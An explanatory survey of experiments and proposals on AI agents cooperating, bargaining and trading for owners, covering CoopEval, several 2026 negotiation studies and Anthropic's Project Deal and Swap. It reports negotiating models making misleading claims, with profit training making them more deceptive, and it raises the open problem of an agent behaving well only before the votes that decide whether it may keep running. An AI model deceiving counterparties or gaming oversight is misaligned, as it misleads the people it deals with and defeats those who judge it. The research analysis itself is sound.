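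Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models cooperate less than ordinary ones. Their o1-mini agents, for example, often chose the group without sanctions and contributed nothing because this maximized their own payoff. The newer models in CoopEval did not show this gap, since those without reasoning also defected when there was no scheme. The instructions may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. CoopEval told the models to maximize their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal. An owner would normally give its agent a goal, so CoopEval is the better guide to how agents will behave in a market.

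Moving between groups is also an easier test of voluntary cooperation than joining a treaty. The benefit was excludable, in the sense used for the shared register, because each group kept its pool for its own members. An agent that avoided the group with sanctions therefore got nothing from that group's contributions.

### What the agents could not refuse

In all four of CoopEval's dilemmas, every player does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, so a fair scheme has no losers to compensate. The tool ban is harder because owner 2 loses 0.05 and will not agree without a payment. The merging cars in the earlier contract experiments faced this problem, but CoopEval does not test whether language models can find a payment that persuades a participant to accept a scheme it would otherwise lose from.

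CoopEval also gave each model the payoffs of all the players, so a model proposing a contract could calculate how much each player would gain by defecting and set the payment accordingly. Owners who negotiate through agents rarely know each other's payoffs, and they have reasons to misstate their own.

The groups were small, with two or three players in CoopEval and seven in the experiment on sanctions. CoopEval's contracts took effect only if every player signed. This rule prevents free riding, but it is harder to satisfy as a group grows. If each agent independently signs 95 percent of the time, three agents all sign 86 percent of the time, ten agents 60 percent, and a hundred agents less than 1 percent. A large group would have to let a contract take effect without some members' signatures. The stable-coalition models predict that few would then sign, and CoopEval's contracts do not test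 that prediction.

No owner chose to take part either. The experimenters selected the models, told them what to pursue and entered them in the games. A model could reject a contract, but it still had to play the same game with the same partners. CoopEval's simulated selection comes closest to giving owners a choice, since it lets them replace an agent that performs badly, but they cannot move to a platform with different rules or keep their agents out of the market.

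## Experiments on AI agents bargaining with private information

In the experiments below, at least one side's values are usually hidden, unlike in CoopEval. When two language models bargain over a price, they still realize most of the available gain. Whether this is a good result depends on how much of that gain is achievable in theory, which differs greatly between experiments.

### How high the ceiling is

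The 84 percent limit for voluntary, balanced schemes applies only when costs and values are equally likely to be anywhere in the same range. Earlier work had shown that the worst case across distributions lies between 32 and 74 percent of the full gain. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that it is exactly 50 percent, so the best scheme always secures at least half the full gain, and for some distributions barely more. The limit is 100 percent if even the most reluctant seller and the least interested buyer could trade at a profit, because a fixed price between the two ranges lets every trade happen.

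The limit also assumes equilibrium play, in which each trader knows the distribution and does the best it can against the other. Real agents may not play this way. Careless agents lose trades for reasons unrelated to private information, so a result below the limit doesn't confirm the theorem. Agents that are more honest than is good for their owners can exceed the limit without refuting the theorem.

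### How much of the gain agents realize

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 price negotiations over 600 consumer goods. Each of five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller against every model, including copies of itself. Each agent had a private limit (the most it could pay or the least it could accept) and could look up the item's highest and lowest past prices. The seller posted an asking price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to exchange messages and binding offers. In 400 cases, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. In the other 200, at least one side would lose money on any deal.

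| Model | Share of gain as buyer | Share of gain as seller | Worthwhile deals closed as buyer | Worthwhile deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

Agents that bargained harder also closed more deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit and then made large concessions, which brought it the largest share and the most deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

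Overall, the agents closed about 94 percent of the worthwhile deals. The theoretical maximum depends on how Bergemann and colleagues drew the private limits. For a Craigslist listing, they set the lowest past price at half the highest. Taking that lowest price as 1, the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and the buyer's anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. As in the simpler uniform case, the best scheme gives up the trades with the smallest gains, here those below 0.14. By direct calculation, it secures 99 percent of the possible gain but completes only 89 percent of the worthwhile trades. For an item whose price has never changed, the best scheme secures 86 percent of the gain from 60 percent of the trades.

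Craigslist listings make up about 60 percent of the catalog, so the agents probably closed more deals than any equilibrium would allow. Bergemann and colleagues mention the impossibility theorem as context for the gains that even the best agents missed, but by this calculation the theorem predicts more missed deals than there were. The agents knew only past prices, not the exact distribution, and they seem to have held out less than the theory assumes.

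#### A higher score that falls short

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a supplier with a known unit cost of 30 bargains with a retailer that resells the goods at 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. The main figures come from the 2,160 negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself. In these, the models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and realized 95.4 percent of the full gain.

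This would be far above the limit in the uniform case where both sides have private values. Here the theory allows even more, because only one side has private information and that information has just two possible values. In equilibrium, the two sides realize practically the whole gain. Models from the strongest tier came close, at 98.9 percent, while those from the weakest averaged 91.0 percent. All of them faced the same incentives, so much of the shortfall probably came from poor calculation. Badly chosen contract terms accounted for 63 percent of the shortfall and failed negotiations for only 24 percent.

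Delay caused a larger loss. Liang and Xu reduced each side's payoff by 10 to 60 percent per round, depending on the setting. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and after this discount they kept 66 percent of the gain instead of 96 percent. Liang and Xu treat the discount as a stress test because two programs can complete a round in seconds. The loss would be real if a manager had to approve every offer.

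#### Scores that are hard to compare with the theory

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colors. A group could make nine proposals per game. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game that revise their estimates of the others' values after each response to an offer.

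With three colors, people reached 59 percent of the upper bound and GPT-4o reached 62 percent. Across versions of the game, the Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 42 to 45 percent. Both language models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

The upper bound is what a planner who knew every value could achieve without making anyone worse off. Nobody has calculated the limit for voluntary trade with private values in this game. The Bayesian agents had the same information as the people, so more was attainable than the people achieved. But these agents accepted every offer that gave them an immediate profit and never held out for a better one, and an owner who wanted the highest payoff might not give its agent that rule.

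Groups with similar totals also bargained differently. People mostly proposed to exchange equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, yet their groups gained the most.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tests two copies of a model bargaining over groceries, where the seller's possible costs are never higher than the buyer's possible values. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00. A fixed price of $2.10 would always work, so the theoretical maximum is 100 percent of deals. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, closed between 97.5 and 100 percent. This is not evidence that they can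 overcome the problem of private information, because the ranges already guaranteed that a deal was worthwhile.

### Deals that lose money

A trade can score well on total gain even when one owner loses from it. Suppose an object is worth 0.7 to the buying agent's owner and costs the seller 0.3. If the agent agrees to pay 0.8, the trade still creates the full gain of 0.4, but the agent's owner is 0.1 worse off.

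Deals at a loss were rare in the main part of Bergemann and colleagues' test. When a worthwhile deal existed, each model accepted a loss less than 1 percent of the time. When none existed, buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4 percent of cases, and sellers in between 0 percent (o3) and 2.3 percent (GPT-4.1). But some sellers did much worse against a particular opponent. When o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. An owner who tests an agent only against mild opponents could therefore underestimate the risk.

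Supply contracts were harder because a retailer has to calculate its expected profit from uncertain demand. Liang and Xu told every model to reject contracts that lost money for one side, but in their main set, the models in the weakest tier agreed to such contracts 19.2 percent of the time. The rate was 0.6 percent in the middle tier and zero in the strongest. GPT-4o-mini alone had a rate of 36.2 percent.

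Losses of this kind violate individual rationality because an agent mistakenly accepts a loss that its owner has forbidden. They differ from losses under the scheme that owners join before they know their costs and values, where the owners consent to the risk.

It is also unwise to base a scheme on agents' mistakes, because owners can detect them and have a reason to fix them. An owner can see in its own accounts that it paid more than its limit. When the agent is negotiating only a simple price, a program can compare each offer with the limit before the agent signs, though for a supply contract it would also need a reliable forecast of demand.

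Training can make agents more likely to accept loss-making deals if the reward does not distinguish those deals from sensible refusals. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small versions of Qwen3, first to imitate negotiations by a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The second stage rewarded the agent's share of the gain, among other things, but gave zero for both a sensible refusal and a loss-making deal. When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model's rate of loss-making sales to GPT-4.1 fell from 4 percent to 0.5 percent after the first stage, then returned to 4 percent after the second. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the rate rose to 6.5 percent. Penalizing deals that break the agent's limit would remove this flaw in the reward.

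### What agents should be told about each other

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether revealing hidden values reduces lost trades, using ten models, including several from the second half of 2026. In some tests, two agents exchanged goods or bargained over the price of one item. In others, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price in an auction. In the main tests, copies of the same model played against each other.

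The researchers varied what each agent knew about the others. In the exchange, for example, an agent always knew its own values. In some runs it also knew which good the other side preferred, and in others it knew the other side's exact values. The auction had similar levels, and the middle one revealed how buyers ranked by value and sellers by cost. The table shows the percentage of the full gain that some of the models realized.

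| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Exchange | GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Exchange | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Exchange | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Knowing exact values helped models that had done poorly with rankings alone and hurt models that had already found good exchanges. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, made more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced the total gain. In the auction, when agents knew the exact values, every model's sellers asked for prices further above their costs, and nearly every model's buyers offered less. Agents could not revise their prices, so trades that would have benefited both sides failed.

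Agents in the last column had no private information about values, so the impossibility theorem did not apply to them. They still lost up to 38 percent of the gain because they disagreed about how to divide it. Such disagreements may also be why agents with hidden values capture a low percentage of the gain in an experiment.

The single-item bargaining does not directly test the 84 percent limit, because Erdogan and colleagues used only pairs of costs and values for which a deal was worthwhile, and scored deals by how evenly the agents split the gain. The agents did know that costs and values were equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 100, as the limit assumes. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement 70 percent of the time when it knew only that a profitable price existed, and 93 percent when it knew the exact values. But knowing the exact values also lowered the average balance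 score of its agreements from 0.84 to 0.24, where 1 is an equal split and 0.24 is a split of about 94 to 6.

Exact values were most useful when a neutral party had them. In another test with four models, a third copy of the model proposed an exchange, which either agent could refuse. The agents realized nearly the full gain when this mediator knew the exact values, but they did better by negotiating directly when it had little information. However, the experimenters supplied the true values. A real platform would have to get them from the owners, who would again have reason to misstate them if the proposal depended on their reports.

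### Honesty as a way past the ceiling

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) studied pairs who each named a price for an object, knowing only their own value for it. Pairs who could talk first realized more of the possible gain than any equilibrium allows, especially when they met face to face. They did so by settling on a single price that reflected both their values. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, by McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, examines how such conversations let people exceed the equilibrium limit.

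Honest agents could do the same. Suppose all costs and values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the two agents trade halfway between their prices if the buyer's is higher. Honest agents name their true numbers, so they make every worthwhile trade. A strategic agent names the price that is best for its owner. A direct calculation gives the following expected payoffs:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Seller's owner | Buyer's owner | Share of full gain |
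|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Strategic | Honest | 0.111 | 0.037 | 89% |
| Strategic | Strategic | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |

Even one honest agent keeps the total above the limit, but its owner ends up with a lower payoff. If the seller switches from an honest agent to a strategic one while the buyer's agent stays honest, the seller's payoff rises by a third and the buyer's falls by more than half. The buyer can then raise its payoff from 0.037 to 0.049 by switching too. Once both sides have fully adjusted to each other, the total is back at the limit, and both are worse off than when both agents were honest.

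A platform might even come to depend on honest participants. *Bilateral trading with naive traders* (Saran, 2011) studies traders who always report truthfully. A designer who knows how common they are can take their gains to subsidize trades between strategic traders. Saran proves that the most efficient scheme takes everything from the honest traders, so a scheme that protects every participant from loss cannot be the most efficient. An honest agent's owner would have good reason to leave a platform that used the most efficient scheme.

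If the rules are fixed, the effect of honesty on the total is less certain. Honest traders complete more worthwhile trades themselves, but strategic traders may respond by demanding more. *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) studies a market where each side has two possible values. For some probabilities, a fully efficient equilibrium exists when all traders are strategic, but not when some are honest. *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication* (Saran, 2012) finds that honest traders can have the opposite effect when traders talk before bidding, because the possibility of meeting an honest trader leads strategic traders to misstate their values less.

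Limited reasoning, like honesty, is a departure from equilibrium that matters. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, considers traders who think only a few steps ahead about what the other will do. The best scheme for them is broadly similar to the one for traders who reason perfectly, except that it can exploit their predictable mistakes. A ceiling calculated for perfect reasoners may therefore be wrong for language models.

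### Whether owners would keep honest agents

Current models are not especially honest bargainers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. When one side knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own, the informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models. GPT-5.2 was also one of the contestants, so the small differences between models are weak evidence of which is more honest, but all five scored well below 2.

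Their misleading claims did not help them, however. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an informed seller got only 29 percent of the gain when bargaining with an uninformed buyer, and an informed buyer got 32 percent with an uninformed seller. The pattern was the same for the other models. The informed agent tended to concede toward the other side's ambitious opening price. An owner who knew something about the other side would have done better not to tell their own agent.

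Training for profit made deception more rewarding. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximize its share of the gain, with no separate reward for lying. Training only the buyer raised its payoff by 34 to 37 percent of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training only the seller lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price exceeded what the item was worth to the untrained buyer.

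Training one model to play both roles against itself gave a result similar to the last row of the table. The two sides closed fewer deals, and total payoffs fell by up to 14 percent of the available gain when one side knew more than the other. A profitable price always existed, so every missed deal wasted a possible gain. An owner could therefore profit by training its own agent, but the owners' combined payoff fell when both sides used trained agents.

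Bergemann and colleagues found that bargaining harder does not always profit even the agent's own owner. After learning to imitate a stronger negotiator, their smaller model raised its share as a seller against GPT-4.1 from 32.5 to 60.6 percent. Its rate of closing worthwhile deals fell by 9.8 percentage points, but its owner still earned more. The larger model's rate fell from 97.3 to 49.3 percent, and its bigger share of each deal did not make up for the lost deals. An owner watching profits would keep the first agent and discard the second, so competition would remove some of the hard bargaining that loses worthwhile deals, but not all of it.

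Developers can't take the choice away from owners by making every agent honest, because an owner can still give an honest agent a false limit, as with agents that can prove what they know. In the example with equally likely costs and values, a seller with a cost of 0.3 who faces honest buyers does best to tell its agent that the cost is 0.53, which leads to the same result as using a strategic agent. If both owners mislead their honest agents as well as they can, the 84 percent limit applies again.

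## Agents trading for real people, and the rules they can leave

In the bargaining experiments, researchers told each agent what an outcome was worth to its owner. An agent that trades for a real person has to first find out what outcomes are worth to that person. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested such trading with its own employees.

### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market for used goods in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees in the San Francisco office volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting the employees, who met afterwards to hand over the goods.

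The agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, participants rated the deals fair to both sides, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. These figures do not measure how much of the possible gain the agents achieved, because that depends on what each item was worth to everyone else in the market.

The number of volunteers is also weak evidence of individual rationality. Anthropic gave every participant $100, adjusted afterwards for what they had bought and sold, so even someone whose agent did nothing came out $100 ahead. The payments totaled $6,900, more than the value of all the goods traded. Participants also agreed beforehand to honor whatever their agents arranged, so they consented ex ante, in the sense used earlier, and gave up the right to refuse a particular deal.

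Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants with Opus closed about two more deals each than those with Haiku; the average across all four markets was between five and six. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

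The price differences are transfers between owners, so they leave the total unchanged. Some of the additional deals may be transfers too, if Opus agents reached willing buyers before Haiku agents did.

The participants barely noticed any of this. They rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06 on a seven-point scale of fairness, where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sales or prices, so an owner who wanted a better result needed a better model.

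### What the agents did not know

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understood their owners. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade for another book. They also ranked ten books. When the agents' rankings were compared with their owners' two books at a time, they agreed on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

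Anthropic considers 61 percent surprisingly good for such a short chat, but agents with that accuracy can still make many bad trades. Suppose an agent is right about any two books with probability 0.61, and two agents agree to swap because each believes its owner prefers the other's book. Both owners gain in 37 percent of such swaps, only one gains in 48 percent, and both lose in 15 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because agents are likely to make most of their mistakes on books that the owner likes about equally, and everyone had brought a book they were happy to lose. Still, a trade that both agents accept can fail individual rationality for their owners even when neither agent bargained badly.

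Anthropic found that the agents traded well on the information they had, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. It then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. As in the first market, the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did.

An agent that doesn't know what its owner wants will report the wrong values even when it is honest, and no payment rule can correct for that. Interviewing owners for longer or asking them to approve each deal would help. Approval would probably have stopped one agent in Project Deal from buying its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. But an owner who can veto each deal is no longer committed in advance (ex ante), so the stricter limits on voluntary trade apply.

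Colleagues trading used goods also had little reason to exploit one another. One participant asked for a friendly agent because he would be dealing with his coworkers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), by contrast, a version of Claude ran a small office shop, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The shop lost money in its first phase. Current models are much stronger, but customers still gain by finding an agent's weak points.

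None of these tests shows what would happen among competing firms. The participants worked for the company that built the agents, the sums were small, and nobody had trained an agent to maximize profit. Participants also could not move to a rival market with different rules. Most importantly, nobody asked them to accept a rule that would cost them money, which is the difficult case in the theory.

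### What joining gives and what refusal costs

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon complained that the agent entered its store without permission and without identifying itself. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. If platforms can refuse agents, users have to choose an agent the platform accepts, shop there themselves or go elsewhere. How voluntary the platform's rules are then depends on whether users can find the same goods elsewhere.

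Technical standards affect access too. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that large markets also need dependable ways to identify and bill agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, meets part of this need with digitally signed records of what owners have authorized their agents to buy.

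Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each agent a permanent identifier that no single platform controls. Marketplaces and other institutions could then issue digitally signed credentials, for example to confirm that an agent had completed its past transactions. A buyer's agent could check the signature and decide whether to trust the issuer.

A simple model shows who would join such a system. Suppose buyers pay 100 for a service that is certain to arrive and proportionally less for one that may not. Sellers' reliability is spread evenly between 60 and 100 percent. Without records, buyers cannot tell sellers apart, so they pay everyone 80. A platform then offers a credential that reveals a seller's exact reliability and costs 5. The three quarters of sellers whose reliability is above 70 percent buy it, and buyers pay the remaining sellers 65.

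| Seller's reliability | Payoff before credentials | Payoff with credential | Payoff without credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| 75% | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| 85% | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 80 | 90 | 65 |

A seller with a reliability of 75 percent joins because it gets 70 by joining and 65 by staying out, but it got 80 before the credential existed. Every seller below 85 percent ends up worse off, although nobody forces them to join. The scheme makes staying out worse, as a fine for refusing would. In this example, the credential only moves money between sellers, minus the fees. A credential raises the total only if buyers use it to avoid wasteful deals, or if sellers become more reliable to earn a better record.

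Refusing to join a scheme can have far worse consequences than a lower price. Tomašev and colleagues mention that regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break rules, and that the law might even forbid transactions with unregistered agents. Only owners who could do without the market would then have a real choice about registering.

### Equal budgets for every owner

A platform that controls shared resources can also use them to correct for inequality between users. Tomašev and colleagues adapt an auction proposed by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for resources such as computing power, data sets or priority in a queue. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if no user would prefer another user's purchases and unspent currency to their own.

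Suppose a pool contains 100 hours of computing time and 100 priority slots. Owner 1 values an hour at 3 and a slot at 1, while owner 2 values an hour at 1 and a slot at 3. Each owner receives 100 credits, and each hour or slot sells for one credit. Owner 1 buys all the hours and owner 2 buys all the slots. Each values their own purchases at 300 and the other's at 100, so neither envies the other.

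An owner that already controls resources has less reason to join. Suppose both owners want only computing time, and owner 1 would contribute 75 of the pool's 100 hours. Equal budgets would leave it with 50, so it would stay out. Equal budgets are therefore easier to agree on when nobody owns the resources yet, or when a public body supplies them.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that owners with better agents may still bid more cleverly, and that the auction assumes everyone whose preferences should count takes part. People who don't have agents, or don't want to send one, would need to be represented in some other way.

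The same currency could reward agents for work toward a public goal, such as slowing climate change. Tomašev and colleagues call this a mission economy. Agents could ignore the rewards. The payer would have to specify the goal well enough that agents could not collect the reward without doing useful work. Critics of earlier mission programs for people and firms have objected that governments favor particular industries, oversimplify the problem and overlook side effects.

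### A vote on whether an agent may run

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose a scheme in which the people an agent affects decide whether it may keep operating. At regular intervals, they can contribute a special currency either to let the agent run or to halt it. For each side, the scheme adds up the square roots of the individual contributions and squares the sum, so many small contributors have more weight than one large contributor who spends the same total amount.

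The agent may run if its support reaches a minimum level and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. This margin can be larger for starting an agent than for letting it continue, which keeps the agent from switching on and off after small changes in opinion. An approved agent receives a digital license for a limited amount of computing, and the chip stops running the agent when the license is used up or expires. A separate safety limit applies however much support the agent has.

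In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters contribute 4 each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters' score is (5 × √4)² = 100 and the opponent's is 36, so the agent runs if the required margin is 64 or less. If these contributions equal what each person stands to gain or lose, running the agent benefits the supporters by a total of 20 and harms the opponent by 36. Running it is therefore inefficient in the sense used here. Chandra and colleagues accept this because they want broad support to be able to outweigh wealth.

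The opponent could reverse the decision by paying each supporter 5 to withdraw, and all six would be better off than if the agent ran. It could also split its 36 among three false identities, giving it a score of *(3 × √12)² = 108*, more than the supporters' 100. The scheme therefore depends on reliable proof that each contributor is a different person. Tomašev and colleagues describe systems that provide this proof through a network of personal contacts or an iris scan.

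#### When support and objection are truthful

Chandra and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, nobody gains by contributing to the wrong side. If the agent runs, the scheme spends all contributions. If it does not, contributors get their money back, plus a bonus that is larger for those who contributed early. For someone who values the agent at *θ*, contributes *c* and would receive a bonus of *b*, a decision to run the agent changes the payoff by:

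*θ − c − b*

For a person whom the agent harms, *θ* is negative, so the expression is negative and the person never gains by supporting the agent. For a person who benefits, the expression is positive only if the contribution and the bonus together are less than the benefit. Suppose a supporter gains 10 from the agent and contributes 4. With a bonus of 3, the supporter is better off by 3 if the agent runs than if it doesn't, and supports it honestly. With a bonus of 8, the supporter is better off by 2 if the agent doesn't run, and will put money on halting it despite benefiting from it.

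The result needs two further assumptions. The scheme also rewards people for good forecasts of the agent's behavior, and the first assumption is that these rewards don't depend on people's contributions. The second is that compensation for harm goes only to objectors whom an independent process has found to be harmed, in amounts that don't depend on their contributions.

This kind of truthfulness concerns only which side a person takes, not whether they contribute as much as the outcome is worth to them, or anything at all. If someone who loses 5 when the agent runs contributes 4 to stop it and fails, they end up with −9, unless the harm is later confirmed and compensated. They would have ended up with −5 by staying silent. The main theorem, which predicts the decision from everyone's true values, assumes that people will contribute up to those values when needed and that the values are common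 knowledge. Its proof also assumes that an objector who cannot change the decision loses nothing by contributing, although the payoff formula subtracts the full contribution from that objector's payoff.

#### Why a company would submit to the vote

Chandra and colleagues expect a regulator to require such a scheme, a cooperative to choose it for an agent its members share, or a laboratory to use a reduced version as an internal check. They do not expect companies to adopt it for commercial reasons. To make the scheme acceptable to the company that operates the agent, they limit the company's liability. The company posts a bond, which it forfeits if an authorized agent causes confirmed harm. If it runs the agent without authorization, its liability is unlimited.

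Suppose an agent earns its company 10 per period, has an 80 percent chance of authorization, and causes confirmed harm in 5 percent of the periods in which it runs. With a bond of 20, the expected loss from harm is 1 per period of operation, so joining is worth *0.8 × (10 − 1) = 7.2* per period on average. If the company could earn 10 in every period by staying out, it would join only if it expected to pay more than 2.8 per period in damages outside the scheme. Joining is voluntary, but the company's reason to join depends on a liability law that it cannot opt out of.

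The scheme is meant for agents with a clearly defined community, reversible effects and results that someone can check. Chandra and colleagues think it suits agents that allocate electricity or shared scientific computing. They exclude personal assistants, because each serves a single person, and competing trading agents, because these have no natural electorate. The scheme could therefore govern a service that all traders on a platform share, such as an agent that allocates server capacity, but not the traders' own agents.

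Even there, the agent might influence the people who vote on it, by behaving especially well before each vote or persuading them that it is more useful than it is. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. One of their partial remedies is to base compensation on confirmed outcomes rather than opinion, but someone must then judge whether harm occurred, because a chip cannot.

### Which rules owners will join

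Whether owners will voluntarily accept a rule depends largely on whether its benefits can be withheld from those who refuse, as the results on shared projects showed.

| Instrument | Can the benefit be withheld from outsiders? | Expected voluntary membership |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a marketplace | Yes | High if there is no equally good alternative |
| Payment guarantee | Yes | High if the fee is below the expected loss from unpaid deals |
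| Reputation record | Mostly | High among reliable agents |
| Limit on negotiating speed between two agents | Yes, by refusing to deal with faster agents | High if the platform can verify speed |
| Limit on total traffic over shared networks | No | Low |
| Ban on collusion between sellers | No | Low, because sellers lose |
| Pause in trading during a crash | No | Low |

Congestion needs two entries because it takes different forms. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate ever faster to get their owners better deals. Suppose two owners get 5 each when their agents negotiate slowly. Negotiating fast costs an owner 1 but takes 2 from a slower opponent. If only one agent is fast, its owner gets 6 and the other gets 3, but if both are fast, each owner gets 4. The two owners can solve this by agreeing to let their agents deal only at the slow speed, provided the platform enforces the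 agreement. But if fast agents also slow down a network that thousands of other owners use, most of the benefit of restraint goes to people outside the agreement.

Collusion is even harder to prevent with a voluntary rule, because the rule would hurt the owners who have to accept it. Suppose sellers have no costs and demand falls evenly from 1 unit at a price of 0 to nothing at a price of 1. Sellers who collude charge 0.5 and together earn 0.25, and their customers gain 0.125. If the sellers compete, the price and their profits fall to zero and the customers gain 0.5. A ban on collusion costs the sellers 0.25 and benefits the customers by 0.375. The customers could in principle pay the sellers to accept the ban, but each customer would prefer to leave the payment to the others.

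A crash can hurt people who never used an agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading is thought to have caused. They call an agent economy permeable if events inside it can affect the wider economy and vice versa. No single owner or platform controls how permeable it is, so reducing the risk is itself a collective action problem.

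Suppose each of 100 platforms can install a system that pauses trading when prices change too quickly. Installing it costs a platform 1 and prevents expected losses of 5, spread evenly over all the platforms. Each platform would pay 1 to save itself 0.05, so none installs it. If all 100 did, each would gain a net 4.

As in the ten-owner model, a smaller group could last if any one member's departure would end the agreement. A group of 21 platforms would achieve 21 percent of the possible gain, but each member would gain only 0.05, while each outsider would gain 1.05.

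### The case for making some rules compulsory

A law requiring all 100 platforms to install the system would secure the whole gain and leave each platform better off by 4. This is the strongest case for compulsion, because the law would make each platform do what it would willingly do if the others did the same. The law would also protect people whose consent nobody would otherwise seek, such as customers or savers who lose money in a crash.

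The case becomes weaker when platforms differ in ways a regulator cannot observe. Suppose each platform's cost of installing the system is known only to that platform, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. The regulator believes each system prevents losses of 5, in which case installing one that costs more than 5 is wasteful. The regulator could require every platform to install the system, or charge 5 to each platform that does not. The table shows the calculated average gain per platform under each policy, first if the system does prevent losses of 5 and then if it prevents only 2.

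| Rule | System prevents losses of 5 | System prevents losses of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each platform decides alone | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |
| Every platform must install it | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| Charge of 5 for not installing it | 1.56 | −0.31 |
| Best possible | 1.56 | 0.25 |

The charge does better than the requirement because each platform compares the charge with its own cost, which the regulator doesn't know. If the regulator has the right figure of 5 and returns the revenue in equal shares, no platform ends up worse off than without any rule. A platform whose cost is above 5 pays the charge, gets back 1.88 and avoids crash losses of 3.12, so it breaks even. The charge must still be compulsory, because the same platform would gain 3.12 if it alone were exempt.

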